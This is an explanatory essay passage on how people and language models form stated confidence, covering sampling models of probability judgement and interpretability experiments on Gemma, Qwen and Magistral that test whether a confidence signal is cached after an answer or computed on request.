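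The list made "Hickok" come to mind more easily without giving any evidence that Buffalo Bill was called Hickok, and participants apparently took that ease as a sign that they knew the answer. This counts against the idea that each answer is stored in memory with a fixed degree of confidence, since reading a list should not then raise that confidence.

It does not show that confidence forms only on request. The name came easily to the participant when she answered, before she rated her confidence. She may have felt sure at once and then put a number on the feeling, in which case she had a stored signal, though a misleading one. Or she may have noticed only when asked for her confidence that the name had come quickly.

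### Estimating from a few remembered cases

According to the sampling account behind the earlier example of rainy days in England, people can produce a sensible probability without having stored one. Zhu and colleagues also apply this account to a visitor at a village fair, who judges her chance of knocking a coconut off its stick from throws she remembers or imagines.

The plain proportion is a poor estimate when the sample is small. If she brings one throw to mind and it succeeds, the proportion is 100%, but nobody should be certain on that basis. Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this by combining the sample with a general expectation about probabilities. If *S* of *N* samples favour the event, the estimate is

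(*S* + *b*) / (*N* + 2*b*),

where *b* is the strength of the prior expectation. In effect, the person adds *b* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to those she counted. If all five samples are successes and *b* is 1, she reports 6/7, or 0.857, instead of 1.

To find a plausible value for *b*, Zhu and colleagues looked at how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance", and at the probabilities people attach to them. The best fit was 0.27, which corresponds to a world where most probabilities are near 0 or 100% and gives a smaller correction.

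| Successes in the sample | Plain proportion | Estimate with *b* = 1 | Estimate with *b* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 5% |

The correction explains why people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Psychologists usually call this tendency conservatism and consider it a bias. Zhu and colleagues consider it a sensible response to having few samples, because the correction makes estimates more accurate on average if the prior expectation is about right.

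In a rival account by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, people report the plain proportion of successes they recall, but they misremember some failures as successes and some successes as failures. If the chance of misremembering each case is *d*, the average estimate is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*, where *p* is the true share of successes in memory. The Bayesian sampler gives the same average when *d* = *b* / (*N* + 2*b*). With five samples and *b* = 1, *d* is 1/7, and both accounts give an average estimate of 79% for an event with *p* = 0.9.

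The two accounts make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is frosty given that it is icy. Zhu and colleagues asked about these in two experiments, and their model fitted the average answers better. For the spread of individual answers, the better model depended on how many samples they assumed people draw. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes estimating that number from how much a person's judgements vary. But both accounts treat the stated probability as a reconstruction, so choosing between them would not show whether the person had stored it.

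Sampling also accounts better than support theory for the finding that people lower their estimates when a question lists unlikely examples. Support theory implies that unpacking should generally raise estimates. But if the examples direct a person's search, unlikely ones may lead her to look for cases that are hard to find, and so to give a lower estimate.

But sampling does not easily explain the estimates of the physicians in Tel Aviv. The formula does predict that average probabilities add up to 100% for two complementary outcomes and to more for four. With five samples and *b* = 1, the four would total 129%. A total near the observed 164% requires about one sample, which gives 167%. With one sample, though, even an impossible outcome would receive 33%, and the physicians gave only 14% to death in hospital. These averages are imprecise, since only 13 physicians judged each outcome, but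 being asked about one outcome probably also made the physicians pay more attention to it.

Sampling accounts don't require a stored number, but they do assume that the person's memory and imagination produce successful throws at a fairly constant rate. Otherwise, her estimates would vary without any pattern. A steady rate makes her likely to arrive at about the same figure each time, but she has no figure in mind beforehand unless she counted the throws last week and roughly remembers the result. Zhu and colleagues assume that, within limits, people draw new samples each time.

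### Asking the same person twice

If people draw new samples for each estimate, a second estimate should contain some information that the first did not. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some participants made a second guess immediately after finishing the questions, and others made it three weeks later. Neither group knew beforehand that they would guess again.

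The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone. When the second guess followed immediately, averaging gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of averaging with another person's guess. When it came three weeks later, averaging gave roughly a third. The second guesses were no better than the first, so participants had not simply looked up the answers.

Averaging two estimates helps more when their errors have less in common, as in the earlier calculation. A participant who guesses again immediately is likely to think of the same airports and remember her first figure. Three weeks later, she may have forgotten that figure and may think of other airports. Samples from memory tend to resemble the ones just before them. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) includes this dependence in a model that also covers confidence and response times.

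However, averaging also helps when people read a fixed signal with fresh noise each time. The benefit would be small at first if they remembered their first guess and stayed close to it. The instructions also asked for a different second guess, which ruled out exact repetition. The experiment does suggest that one guess rarely uses everything a person knows. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because participants were estimating the share of airports, a fact about the world that happens to be a percentage, and not rating how sure they were.

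### Confidence from agreement among one's own thoughts

Asher Koriat's *self-consistency model*, set out in full in 2012, applies sampling to confidence in an answer. In this model, a person choosing between two answers brings several considerations to mind, picks the answer most of them favour, and bases her confidence on how strongly they agree. If six of the seven things Ruth thinks of favour Canberra, she will be more confident than if only four do.

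Suppose each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring Canberra, and Ruth draws seven. She will choose Canberra 87% of the time, and when she does, an average of 74% of her considerations will support it. The other 13% of the time she will choose Sydney, with average support of 61%. So she should be less confident when she gives her less usual answer. Koriat found this when he asked people the same questions repeatedly. He also found that people were more confident in the answers that most other participants chose. He explains this by supposing that people draw largely on the same set of considerations.

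This calculation doesn't depend on Canberra being right. If most of what people know about Australia points to Sydney, they should usually choose Sydney, and be more confident when they do than when they choose Canberra. Koriat found questions like this, which most people answered wrongly and with more confidence than the people who answered correctly. Confidence based on agreement is a good guide to accuracy only when people's considerations mostly favour the correct answer.

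Another explanation is that the popular answer is more familiar, which makes people both choose it and feel sure of it. Kelley and Lindsay found that an answer coming to mind easily can be enough to raise confidence, so the correlation between confidence and popularity does not prove that people tally considerations.

If Koriat is right, Ruth's confidence is a by-product of answering. She did not have it before her friend asked for the capital of Australia. But the agreement among her considerations already existed when she said "Canberra", before he asked how sure she was.

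## When does a language model compute the confidence it states?

On Koriat's account, Ruth already has what she needs to form her confidence by the time she says "Canberra", but nobody can look inside her head at that moment to check. Researchers can look inside a language model if its developer has published its parameters, the values set by training. Kumaran and colleagues examined three such models: Google's Gemma 3 27B (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B (7 billion), and Mistral's Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most of the experiments used Gemma.

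The researchers wanted to know whether a model forms a confidence signal around the end of its answer and retrieves it on request (cached retrieval), or computes its confidence only when it has to state it (just-in-time computation).

### The prompt and three positions in it

Gemma first answered 7,858 trivia questions and got 77% of them right. In a separate run, the researchers showed it each question with its answer and asked for a rating.

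The prompt for this second run began with a statement that Gemma would see a question and "an answer you previously provided before". The question, the answer and a line break came next, followed by an instruction to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. Gemma had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without giving any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:". Each phrase began with a different token, so the first token Gemma produced identified its rating.

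Three token positions matter below. The *answer colon* is the token just before the answer, where a model writing an answer generates the first word. The *line break* comes just after the answer. The *rating colon* is the final colon, just before the rating.

The researchers' main control was the token immediately after the line break. If disturbing any token near the answer were enough to disrupt the rating, disturbing this one should disrupt it too.

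Gemma has 62 layers, and information moves between tokens only as the model works through those layers in order. If the rating colon gets a signal from the line break, the signal must be present at the line break in an earlier layer than the one where the rating colon uses it. So if cached retrieval is right, interventions should work at the line break in earlier layers and at the rating colon in later ones.

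### Changing the signal

The researchers began with steering. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions that it had rated "Almost certain", did the same for 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the second average from the first. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference reflected its stated confidence and not whether it was right. While Gemma rated 200 other questions, they added this difference to the activation at one position in one layer, or subtracted it. The change was 6% or 15% of the activation's size.

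Under both hypotheses, steering should work at the rating colon. It should work at the line break only under cached retrieval, because under the other hypothesis nothing there represents confidence. Adding the difference at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the rating colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the control token, the answer colon or the first token of the answer. It did work at the answer's last token, the first point where Gemma has the whole answer.

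A push of this kind might work through a sensitivity that the model doesn't normally use. Patching is less open to this objection, because it restores an activation that Gemma produced. The researchers took 200 questions for which Gemma had given high confidence ratings and replaced the answer, as it entered the first layer, with an average over the answers to 100 other questions. With the original answer removed, Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest category. The researchers then restored the original activation at a single position and layer.

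If Gemma computed its confidence just in time, restoring the line break shouldn't help, because the model would still have to compute the rating from a garbled answer at the rating colon. If it retrieved a cached confidence, at least part of the rating should return. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. For example, a rating that had fallen from 85% to 5% would rise to about 24%. Restoring the rating colon in later layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but this was inevitable because the model produces its output from that position.

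Kumaran and colleagues expected only a partial recovery, because the garbled answer still affected every other position and layer. That is reasonable, but the recovery would also be partial if the line break contributed only modestly to the rating.

Patching tests whether the activation at the line break is enough to produce a rating. To test whether Gemma needs that activation, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This should disrupt the rating under cached retrieval, but not under the just-in-time hypothesis, since Gemma can still use the question and the answer.

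Kumaran and colleagues measured how often the rating changed and how strongly Gemma still favoured its original rating. They didn't measure whether confidence rose or fell, because they don't treat this average as medium confidence, just as the average of "brilliant" and "terrible" wouldn't mean "mediocre". Replacing the line break partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Replacing the rating colon also partly disrupted them, after layer 30. Replacing the control token had no effect.

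All three results would also make sense if the line break merely held a copy of the answer. Steering might distort the copy, patching would restore it, and averaging would destroy it. To test this, the researchers took a question that Gemma had rated highly and replaced its line-break activation with one from a question it had rated low, and did the reverse. They also swapped activations between questions with similar ratings, to measure how much any foreign activation disrupts the model. If the line break holds confidence rather than only the answer's content, the new rating should move towards that of the question that supplied the activation.

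The ratings moved towards the donor's, most at layer 26, and they moved further than in swaps between questions with similar ratings. The same happened at the rating colon in later layers but not at the control token. Each group had 400 questions, but Gemma rarely gave low ratings, so the researchers had only 221 low-confidence questions and used some more than once.

Swapping activations doesn't fully separate a stored confidence judgement from the information needed to compute one. If the activation from a shaky answer carries a summary of that question and answer, later layers could compute a low rating from the summary. The steering result makes this less likely, because averaging over 25 unrelated questions should remove most of what is specific to each. What remains is something that "Almost certain" answers share and "No chance" answers lack, and adding it at the line break raises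 the rating.

### Tracing the route to the rating

If the rating colon retrieves a signal from the line break, preventing it from reading the line break should change some ratings, while preventing it from reading the question and answer should make little difference. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the colon needs to read the question and answer.

With the original prompt, neither block had more effect than blocking the control token. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the length of the request, which puts more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the rating colon. Any of these tokens could relay the signal from the line break. To test this, they wrote a much shorter prompt that asked only for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked connections in 12 consecutive layers at a time. The table gives the share of ratings that changed.

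| Connection blocked | Short request | Long request |
|---|---|---|
| Rating colon reading the control token | about 10% | about 10% |
| Rating colon reading the question and answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| Rating colon reading the line break | about 21% | no effect |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | – |
| Every later token reading the line break | – | 20% |
| Every later token reading the last token of the answer | – | 50% |
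| The same, but the line break can still read it | – | 20% |
| Every later token reading any of the answer | – | 70% |
| The same, but the line break can still read it | – | 40% |

With the short request, the line break mattered, but the question and answer did not. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer had the greatest effect in layers 22 to 28, and blocking the rating colon from attending to the line break had the greatest effect in layers 30 to 36. We would expect this order if information moves first from the answer to the line break and then from the line break to the rating colon.

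The effect is modest. Blocking the control token changed about 10% of ratings, so blocking the line break accounts for roughly another 11 percentage points. In the remaining cases, Gemma gave the same rating without direct access to the supposed store.

The results for the long request support the explanation that the signal travels by other routes, because blocking every later token from reading the line break did change ratings. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When only the line break could read it, 40% changed. Letting the line break read the answer therefore preserved the rating in about 30 cases out of 100, but in another 40 the rating also depended on some other token reading the answer.

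Kumaran and colleagues say that their blocking experiments rule out just-in-time computation, which they define narrowly as computation at the rating colon itself. The other tokens that attend to the answer in the long prompt come after the line break, and nearly all of them belong to the request for a rating. The model could start evaluating the answer at some of these tokens, as soon as the prompt mentions confidence and before the final colon. This would still be a reconstruction, because the request would have triggered it. The experiments make it unlikely that Gemma's confidence comes entirely from such a process, but they don't rule out that it contributes. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway, not the only one.

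The results for Magistral show more clearly that confidence need not be stored only at the line break. Before asking for a rating, the researchers gave the model its full written reasoning along with its answer. Restoring the activations at the line break again recovered much of the lost confidence, but replacing them with an average had no effect. Probes could predict the rating from activations throughout the reasoning, and did so increasingly well towards the end. At the last token of the reasoning, they did about as well as at the line break. Magistral could therefore lose the signal at the line break and still use it from elsewhere. It was also difficult to test, because it rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

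### More than the probability of the words

The signal at the line break might only record how probable the answer's tokens were when the model generated them. The rating would then be first-order confidence, taken from the same source as the answer. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens: the average, the lowest, the highest, the spread, the first token's and the last token's.

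Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, where 100% would mean predicting every rating exactly. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. In another analysis, line-break activations alone explained about 75%, while those at the answer colon explained about 20%. The two line-break figures probably differ because one regression used a fixed safeguard against overfitting and the other used one tuned to the data. This matters when each activation contains 5,376 numbers and there are only about 3,000 questions to learn from.

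The line break's advantage in prediction is less impressive than it looks, because it supplied thousands of numbers and the log-probabilities supplied only six. The low figure for log-probabilities is more informative. The log-probabilities came from the run in which Gemma wrote its answers, under a different prompt, which might have weakened their relationship with the later ratings. But Gemma had also rated its confidence in that first run, and the average log-probability explained even less of the variation in those ratings (4.9%) than in the later ones (8.4%).

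The interventions support the same conclusion. A model chooses the first word of its answer at the colon before the answer, but steering, restoring or averaging the activation there did not affect the confidence rating. Steering also had no effect at the first token of the answer, where Gemma would choose the second. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating is based on a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, as in second-order theories of human confidence.

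The average log-probability still separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, also found that the scores behind a choice can behave much like the evidence total in theories of human decisions. Models chose between two answers about an image, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. In a version of Qwen, choices with a larger gap between the two answers' scores were more likely to be right, even among equally difficult images. As the images got easier, the gap grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong.

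We would expect this if the gap measured noisy evidence, since an error on an easy image usually means that the evidence only slightly favoured the wrong option. So a first-order signal can be a good basis for confidence when a model chooses between two labelled options. But the log-probability of a free-text trivia answer also depends on how many ways there are to phrase it.

However, a second evaluation may assess something other than truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that confidence ratings mainly reflect a model's readiness to stand by its answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small circuit that inflates these ratings.

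### Does the same signal help a model notice its mistakes?

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) followed up the line-break signal in a different task. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. In a new run, it was given each question with its answer and judged, yes or no, whether the answer was correct. It then answered the question again.

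When asked a yes-or-no question about its own answers, Gemma responded "yes" for 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, its stated confidence predicted moderately well which ones would get a "no" (AUROC about 0.7), while the log-probabilities did no better than chance. A probe reading the activation at the line break before the question reached 0.96, so Gemma's response was already largely predictable at that point.

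Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could never conclude it had made an error, because its answer is by definition the one it found most probable, but this holds only when there are two options. With three, Ruth might give Canberra 40%, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 25%. She would answer Canberra and could infer from the same probabilities that she was more likely wrong than right, although they would give her no reason to prefer another city. Noticing a likely mistake is therefore not enough to prove that a model evaluates its answer separately. Log-probabilities failed to predict which mistakes Gemma would reject, and this is much better evidence of a separate evaluation.

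The researchers then repeated the patching and averaging experiments on 1,000 questions. They measured error detection by *d′*, which is zero when a model says yes as readily to wrong answers as to right ones and rises as it tells them apart. Garbling the answer reduced *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of

(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 74%.

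Restoring the activations at the last token of the answer recovered nearly all of it, in earlier layers. Restoring those at the control token had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from them.

This recovery is much larger than the 24% for confidence ratings. But replacing the line break with an average barely affected error detection, whereas replacing the last token of the answer eliminated it. At layer 27, replacing only the last token left *d′* at 0.82, and replacing the line break as well reduced it to 0.31. Gemma therefore uses the line break when the last token has been replaced but doesn't need it otherwise. Qwen showed the same pattern.

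If the last token of the answer and the line break hold much the same signal, the signal was probably already forming as the answer ended. The researchers focus on the line break because it isn't part of the answer. When they disturb the last token, they can't tell whether they have damaged an evaluation or the answer that the model needs to evaluate. The line break is therefore a better place to study the signal, but it may not be where the model mainly stores it.

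Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on its first answers to 79.2% on its second. It always chose its most probable next token, so the researchers argue that random sampling can't explain the gain and that the later evaluation must have led it to assess the alternatives differently. But the prompt had also changed. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second attempts were usually longer and often included some. Writing a few sentences about the question may have helped Gemma find a better answer.

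The line break also contained some information about which of its mistakes Gemma could correct. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence did not predict which new answers would be correct. A probe at the line break predicted this with an AUROC of 0.61, only slightly better than guessing. On a different task, in which Gemma judged whether one statement followed from another, the AUROC was 0.86.

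### Confidence in an answer that somebody else wrote

The researchers also gave Gemma wrong answers that another model had invented, and described them as a candidate's answers. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those on the right topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated field. Its average stated confidence fell in the same order, from 31% to 12% to 6%. Probes at the line break predicted Gemma's verdicts on these answers at least as well as its verdicts on its own answers.

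The signal at the line break therefore can't simply be left over from producing the answer, because Gemma evaluated these answers when it read them, even though it had not produced them. It may evaluate its own answers the same way. Similarly, Ruth could judge a stranger's "Sydney" as soon as she heard it, without first searching her memory for a capital.

Gemma accepted more of its own mistakes, 59% on the same set of questions. A model's own mistakes are naturally answers that it rates as plausible, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily show a bias towards its own answers.

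In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) trace much of the overconfidence in language models to a failure to take their own answer into account when stating confidence. This seems to conflict with Gemma's ratings, which clearly depended on the answer it saw. But most of the invented answers were easier to recognise as wrong than a model's own mistakes, so a model could reject them and still take too little account of its own answer when stating confidence.

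### Did anything before the answer hint at a rating?

The case for cached retrieval depends on the request for a confidence rating coming after the line break. But the request came earlier in the run where Gemma wrote its answers, because the instructions asked for both an answer and a confidence rating before giving the question (see the appendix to the follow-up).

But the researchers intervened only in the second run, which carried over only the words of the answer from the first. The earlier request could have influenced which words Gemma wrote, but not the activations that the researchers measured and changed.

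The second run has a weaker form of the same problem. In the appendix to the original paper, each rating prompt opens with a sentence about an answer or response the model had provided earlier. This sentence doesn't mention confidence, but a text that shows someone their earlier answer is quite likely to continue with a question about whether it was right. A model trained on many exercises and exam scripts may well begin to evaluate the answer after such an opening. Kumaran and colleagues write that the signal forms "before the model is aware a rating will be requested". It is safer to say that it forms before the request, in a text that already suggests an assessment.

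The follow-up prompt drops that opening sentence and begins with the question, yet the probe at the line break still predicted Gemma's verdict. This suggests that the hint isn't essential. However, the prompt still labelled the answer as "your answer" or a candidate's, and the probe predicted a yes-or-no verdict, which is related to the confidence rating but not the same. A more direct test would put the question and answer in an ordinary conversation or a quiz transcript, with no sign that anyone will assess the answer, and look for the same signal at its end.

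Kumaran and colleagues say that Gemma's activation at the line break is exactly the same whether it is shown its answer or writes the answer itself. That would be true if the preceding text were identical, because a model processes its own words in the same way as words it is given, but the preceding text differed between the two runs. The experiments therefore show what happens when a model reads an answer, and we have to infer that much the same happens when it has just written one.

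### Other models and other questions

The patching and swap results broadly held for Qwen and Magistral, for a prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 100, and for Gemma on mathematics problems and a multiple-choice test. These models are small or medium-sized, and the largest commercial models may work differently. Outsiders can't run these experiments on a model whose developer keeps its activations private.

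All six researchers behind the original study disclose that they work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. A finding of "sophisticated self-evaluation" reflects well on their employer's product, but two of the three models come from other companies, and anyone can download all three and repeat the tests. The follow-up has the same lead researcher and several of the same colleagues, so it isn't an independent replication.

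All of these questions have answers that are already right or wrong when the model gives them. With a forecast, the model has no earlier answer to evaluate, and there is no line break between an answer and a rating. A model might still assess a government's prospects while reading the question, but these experiments give no evidence that it does.

### Signals before the answer

Gemma's signal appears before the request but after all or most of the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found information about accuracy even earlier. In *No Answer Needed*, they recorded the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. Probes trained on general trivia predicted whether the answer would be correct, including on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated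 predictions. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe's score had usually been low.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. A probe at the last token of the task predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. Predicting from the length of the task alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

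These probes show that the information is present, but not that a model uses it when it states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) also distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, which it can estimate from the problem alone, from the chance that the answer it has written is correct. A signal found before the answer concerns the first. Ruth may expect to get this question right because she is good at capitals, then doubt her answer when she hears herself say "Sydney".

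In the follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of information in Gemma. They had it answer each question 20 times with random variation and used the share of correct answers to measure how reliably it knew the subject. They trained one probe at the line break to predict this share and another to predict the yes-or-no verdict. The two probes weighted the activations in almost unrelated ways (cosine similarity 0.007, where 1 would mean the same direction).

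Two probes can use very different weights and still give similar scores, because many of the numbers in an activation rise and fall together. In a second, more convincing comparison, the researchers used Gemma's stated confidence, its verdict, the log-probability and its reliability on the question to predict whether it would change its answer. Adding the verdict probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. The activation at the line break therefore contained information about the particular answer that Gemma's general knowledge of the subject did not account for and its stated confidence did not fully express.

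## What does a language model's stated confidence measure?

Gemma's activation just after an answer affects the confidence it states, but the activation may not measure the chance that the answer is right. If Ruth says she is 70% sure of Canberra, her friend will take this as her estimate of the chance that Canberra is correct, but it might be closer to how willing she is to hand in "Canberra" on a quiz. People mostly hand in answers they believe, so to distinguish the two, researchers need cases where willingness to hand in an answer differs from the estimated chance that it is correct.

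### Confidence and the decision to withhold an answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence. They gave four models, including Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They recorded log-probability confidence and, in a separate run, stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline to answer.

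A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. This effect was roughly ten times as large as those of other possible influences, such as the topic and wording of the question. The researchers described the decision as a soft threshold. In a simplified version, if *C* is the model's confidence, its chance of declining is

1 / (1 + e^(*bC* − *a*)).

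With *a* = 4 and *b* = 8, for example, the model declines 83% of the time when its confidence is 30%, half the time at 50%, and 17% of the time at 70%.

Gemma declined to answer less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence. But the researchers had built the steering direction from the difference between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so steering along it was likely to change how often Gemma declined, whatever else the direction represented.

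They also found that stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after they controlled for log-probability confidence, although it was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. This combination is odd if stated confidence is simply an estimate of the chance of being right.

Kumaran investigated this in June 2026 with a new experiment. A model answered a question and, in a separate run, rated its confidence. Nothing at this stage mentioned the option to abstain. Later the model saw its answer again, without the rating, and either committed to it or abstained. A fictitious user would then see either the answer or "I don't know".

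For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated how well it predicted the decision and how well it predicted whether the answer was correct, then subtracted:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model committed to had received higher confidence than one it withheld. Four models that answer without written reasoning were given two sets of multiple-choice questions, making eight combinations of model and question set.

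| Measure of confidence | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, choosing one of ten phrases | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated, as a number from 0 to 100 | +0.20 (seven combinations) | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Log-probability | +0.018 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence was usually a better predictor of what the model would do than of whether it was right. Log-probabilities predicted both about equally well. They also predicted correctness better than the ten-phrase ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65.

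The gap for stated confidence also appeared in four models that reason in writing before they answer, where it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make for these models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than log-probabilities did. The log-probabilities may have done worse because they came from a single point in the text and missed much of the uncertainty in the reasoning. The finding that log-probabilities are the better guide to whether an answer is right therefore applies mainly to models that answer directly.

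### A threshold could produce the same gap

A confidence rating can predict behaviour better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only an estimate of the chance of being right. In the opening section, Ruth rated her answers only by how likely she thought they were to be right. She gave half of them 90% and half 60%, and her ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71. If she withholds every answer she rated at 60%, the same ratings predict which answers she withholds with an AUROC of 1, which is 0.29 higher.

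Kumaran tries to solve this problem by using log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence that an answer is right. Kumaran removes the part of each rating that a straight-line fit to the log-probabilities can predict, then tests whether the remainder predicts correctness and abstention. If the ratings were only a noisy copy of that evidence, Kumaran argues, the remainder would be random error and would predict neither. Kumaran also does the reverse, removing from the log-probabilities whatever the ratings can predict.

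| What remains | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-phrase rating, without what it shares with log-probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Log-probability, without what it shares with the rating | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of the rating that the log-probabilities didn't explain had almost no relation to truth, but it still predicted whether the model abstained. The model didn't see its rating when it decided whether to abstain, so the rating and the decision probably both depend on something the log-probabilities don't capture.

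This common factor could still be a mistaken estimate of the chance of being right. Suppose two answers both have a log-probability confidence of 70%, but the model estimates, without good reason, that one is 80% likely to be right and the other 50%. If it withholds anything below 60%, the 30-point difference predicts which answer it withholds but not which is correct. This matches the pattern in the table, even though the model in this example has no separate inclination to commit. The analysis therefore shows that the ratings aren't just a noisy version of the log-probabilities, but not that they measure something other than belief.

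### Readiness to commit or mistaken belief?

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a readout of *commit-readiness*, a model's disposition to stand by its answer. Part of the evidence comes from probes on Gemma 4 31B's activation just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether Gemma would later withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision to withhold appeared after Gemma had an answer. The first probe's scores also formed two clusters, the smaller of which contained about 16% of the answers, close to the 15% that Gemma later withheld.

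Gemma's decision comes from its own computation, so a probe could in principle predict it perfectly from the activations. A probe can predict correctness only as far as the activations contain information about the facts. We would therefore see a large difference between the probes, such as 0.94 versus 0.66, even if Gemma did estimate its chance of being right but its estimates were often wrong.

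The steering result is better evidence that the ratings and the decision have a common cause. Kumaran found the direction in Gemma 4's activations that separated high ratings from low ones, and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for log-probabilities. Steering Gemma towards low confidence along the remaining direction, at the point where it decides whether to abstain, made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already rarely abstained. Unlike the steering direction in the March study, this one came from ratings that the model gave when it had no option to abstain.

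The part of the log-probability direction not shared with the ratings also changed how often Gemma abstained, so the decision to abstain seems to depend on both. Kumaran could run this test on only one model because the two directions overlapped too much to separate in Gemma 3.

It is still unclear whether commit-readiness is an alternative to belief. Ramsey proposed measuring a degree of belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it, so on his view a report of belief should predict what the speaker does. If Ruth had learned from a bad atlas that Sydney is Australia's capital, she would say she was 95% sure and give "Sydney" as her answer. Her rating would predict her behaviour much better than it predicted the truth, but it would still be her honest estimate of how likely she was to be right. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can count as confidence.

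One way to separate belief in an answer from willingness to give it would be to raise the penalty for an error before asking for the rating. If a wrong answer now loses Ruth ten points, she should be less willing to hand in her answer about Canberra, but her belief in it shouldn't change. Kumaran tried a less cautious prompt for the second stage, and the models abstained less. But they had given their ratings in separate runs that didn't mention abstaining, so we don't know whether the ratings would have changed too.

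### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the internals of versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one prompt, they asked the model just to answer a question. In another, they asked how confident it was that it could answer correctly, without letting it answer. To measure how reliably the model could answer each question, they had it answer 50 times and calculated the share of correct answers.

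In a version of Qwen, a probe on activations from the answer-only prompt gave scores that correlated at 0.80 with this share. Another probe, on activations from the confidence-only prompt, predicted stated confidence well. The two probes' weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence along separate directions, and that its ratings are poor because it doesn't use the information it has about accuracy.

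A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this, as it was for the two probes on Gemma in the previous section. If two of the numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, a probe with weights (1, 0) on them and a probe with weights (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but give exactly the same scores. Miao and Ungar's probes also came from different prompts, which could change the weights.

When Miao and Ungar instead compared differences between average activations (high minus low confidence, and high minus low accuracy), they found some overlap under the confidence-only prompt, where the cosine reached 0.26. When a prompt asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the direction towards higher confidence partly pointed towards lower accuracy.

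Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have caused the reversal. The request to do both tasks might have caused it.

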